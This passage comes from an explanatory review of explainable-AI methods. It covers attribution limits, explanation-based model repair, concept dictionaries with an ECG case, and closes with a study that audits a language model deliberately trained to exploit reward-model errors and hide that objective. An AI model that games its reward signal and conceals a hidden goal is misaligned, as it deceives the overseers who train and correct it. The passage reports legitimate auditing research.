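This criticism does not undermine the discovery of the source tag on horse pictures, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing the pictures. It applies when the heat map is the only evidence, especially if the highlighted object stands out anyway. Clark and colleagues give the example of brain lesions, which often look different from the surrounding tissue on a scan. A heat map that highlights the lesion may seem to show that the model has learned the right feature, even though an edge detector would have highlighted it too. For the same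 reason, benchmarks that insert conspicuous artificial lesions may make explanation methods look better than they are.

### A mathematical limit on attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of these failures don't depend on the choice of pictures or networks. They consider methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, have both properties.

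An example with a single input shows the difficulty. Let x be the opacity of a watermark, from 0 to 1, and take two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both models give 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With only one input, completeness requires the input's score at x = 1 to be 1 − 0 = 1 for both models. But reducing the opacity slightly to 0.9 lowers f to 0.9 and raises g to 1.08. A user therefore can't tell from the score whether making the watermark fainter would raise or lower the output.

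By the general theorem, a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at questions like this one for any reasonably flexible class of models, including neural networks. The results also cover the question of whether a model relies on a spurious feature. They limit what a method can guarantee, but its scores may still be informative for some models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then evaluating it repeatedly on suitably changed inputs. In the example, one extra evaluation at 0.9 is enough.

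### Repairing a model with explanations

The evidence for explanations is stronger when people use them to repair a model. Delzer and Bender compared three repair methods based on explanations with two that don't use them. They made the conditions hard by using little data and a very strong spurious correlation, which was also present in the validation data used to choose settings.

Two of the explanation-based methods use concept vectors like those in TCAV. The simpler one, P-ClArC, removes the watermark from the network's internal values. If a stands for these values, v for the watermark's direction (with length 1) and m for the average values of images without the watermark, it replaces a with

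a − (v · a) × v + (v · m) × v

Afterwards, all images have the same amount of "watermark", so the later layers can't use it to tell them apart. If a relevant feature points partly in the same direction, the method also removes part of that feature. The second method, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to this direction.

The third is counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, which works in four steps.

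1. Generate a counterfactual for each image, a small and realistic change that reverses the model's answer.
2. Ask a teacher, either an expert or a reliable model, whether the right answer has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the model responded to a wrong feature. Add the altered image to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the model and repeat if necessary.

For instance, a model meant to recognise smiles might change its answer because the counterfactual has a bolder watermark, though the mouth is the same. The teacher labels the new image "not smiling", so the model gets an example of a straight face with a bold watermark. The method can therefore supply kinds of example that were absent from the data.

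The methods not based on explanations were group distributionally robust optimisation and retraining only the network's last layer on a sample with equal numbers from each group. Delzer and Bender report that the explanation-based methods generally did better, and that CFKD improved performance on new data most consistently. Bender is one of CFKD's inventors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

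This is good evidence that explanations help repair models, but weaker evidence that they help discover wrong features. All the methods except CFKD need labels showing which training images contain the spurious feature. The researchers tested each of these methods both with the true labels and with labels from SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps for a person to inspect. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions to the correlation were very rare, which are the cases where people most need help. CFKD does not need these labels, but its teacher must be able to recognise that a watermark has nothing to do with smiling.

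Delzer and Bender found that the rarity of exceptions to the spurious correlation also made choosing models and settings unreliable, and they consider this a serious obstacle to using the methods in practice. For example, if a validation set has 200 images and the correlation fails in 2% of them, only four images can show whether a repair has worked, and a single mistake changes the measured accuracy on them by 25 percentage points.

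### Explanations in a chosen vocabulary

Researchers have also tried to make explanations easier to read. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, describe a method called DictXAI, which replaces pixels with a dictionary of larger elements, such as strokes or waveforms. It first expresses the input as a weighted sum of a few elements, plus a remainder for whatever the dictionary can't express:

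x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + remainder

The sum is exactly the original input, so the model's output doesn't change. A standard attribution method then gives each element a score.

They tested it on handwritten digits, adding a watermark to every training image of a 6. They removed the dictionary elements that overlapped most with the watermark in the heat maps, trained a new network on the cleaned images, and tested that network on images where the watermark appeared equally often with every digit. For three different watermarks, its accuracy differed by 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points from that of a network trained without a watermark. Removing pixels or wave patterns chosen by other methods worked less well.

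However, the researchers used the watermark's location to decide which elements to remove, both to imitate a human supervisor and to treat all the methods equally. They also tried many numbers of elements and compared the results on test images without the spurious correlation. Someone who didn't know about the watermark would have neither its location nor such a test set. The experiment shows that the dictionary can cleanly separate a known artefact from the digit, but it doesn't show that the dictionary would help anyone find an unknown one.

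Their experiment on heart recordings comes closer to a discovery. A network classified ten-second electrocardiograms by the width of the QRS complex, the sharp spike that appears when the heart's main chambers contract. A wide complex can be a sign of heart disease. The network classified 95% of the test recordings correctly. Ordinary relevance propagation highlighted the tall parts of the signal, from which the researchers learned little. They then used a dictionary of 300,000 waveforms of different shapes, widths and positions. The scores suggested that the network mainly detected wide complexes, and classified a recording as "narrow" whenever it didn't detect one.

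This led to the prediction that if noise obscured the signal, the network would miss wide complexes and classify those patients as normal. When the researchers added moderate noise to the recordings, the outputs shifted towards "narrow", although very strong noise reversed the trend. A hospital would want to know about this weakness before using the network with wearable monitors, whose recordings are often noisy, but could not have learned of it from the 95% score.

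The network used the right feature here, because it was supposed to measure the width of the complex. The researchers had also built the dictionary from mathematical curves chosen to model the parts of a normal or abnormal heartbeat. If the network had relied on electrical interference from one hospital's equipment, some of its score might have ended up in the unnamed remainder. But the explanation did suggest a test that the researchers could then carry out, as one did for the defect detector that Kauffmann and colleagues found to rely on fine detail.

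### Auditing a language model with a hidden objective

Researchers have also planted flaws in language models to test how well people can investigate such models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit supposed errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing these errors, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the errors and to conceal this objective.

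Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three identified the hidden objective. Those three teams had access to the model's weights and training data. Their methods included searching the data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and examining the network with sparse autoencoders, which break its internal values down into many separate features, only a few of them active at a time. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it didn't find the objective.

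This is the most encouraging result of its kind, because the teams had no list of suspected flaws. It doesn't show how much looking inside the network contributed to the success, since the three successful teams also had the training data, in which invented documents described the errors in plain words. An X-ray archive contains no document stating that one hospital's scanner is associated with pneumonia. The teams also knew they were in an auditing exercise, so they had a reason to keep looking when their first attempts found nothing. Someone who audits an ordinary model and finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the search stopped too early.
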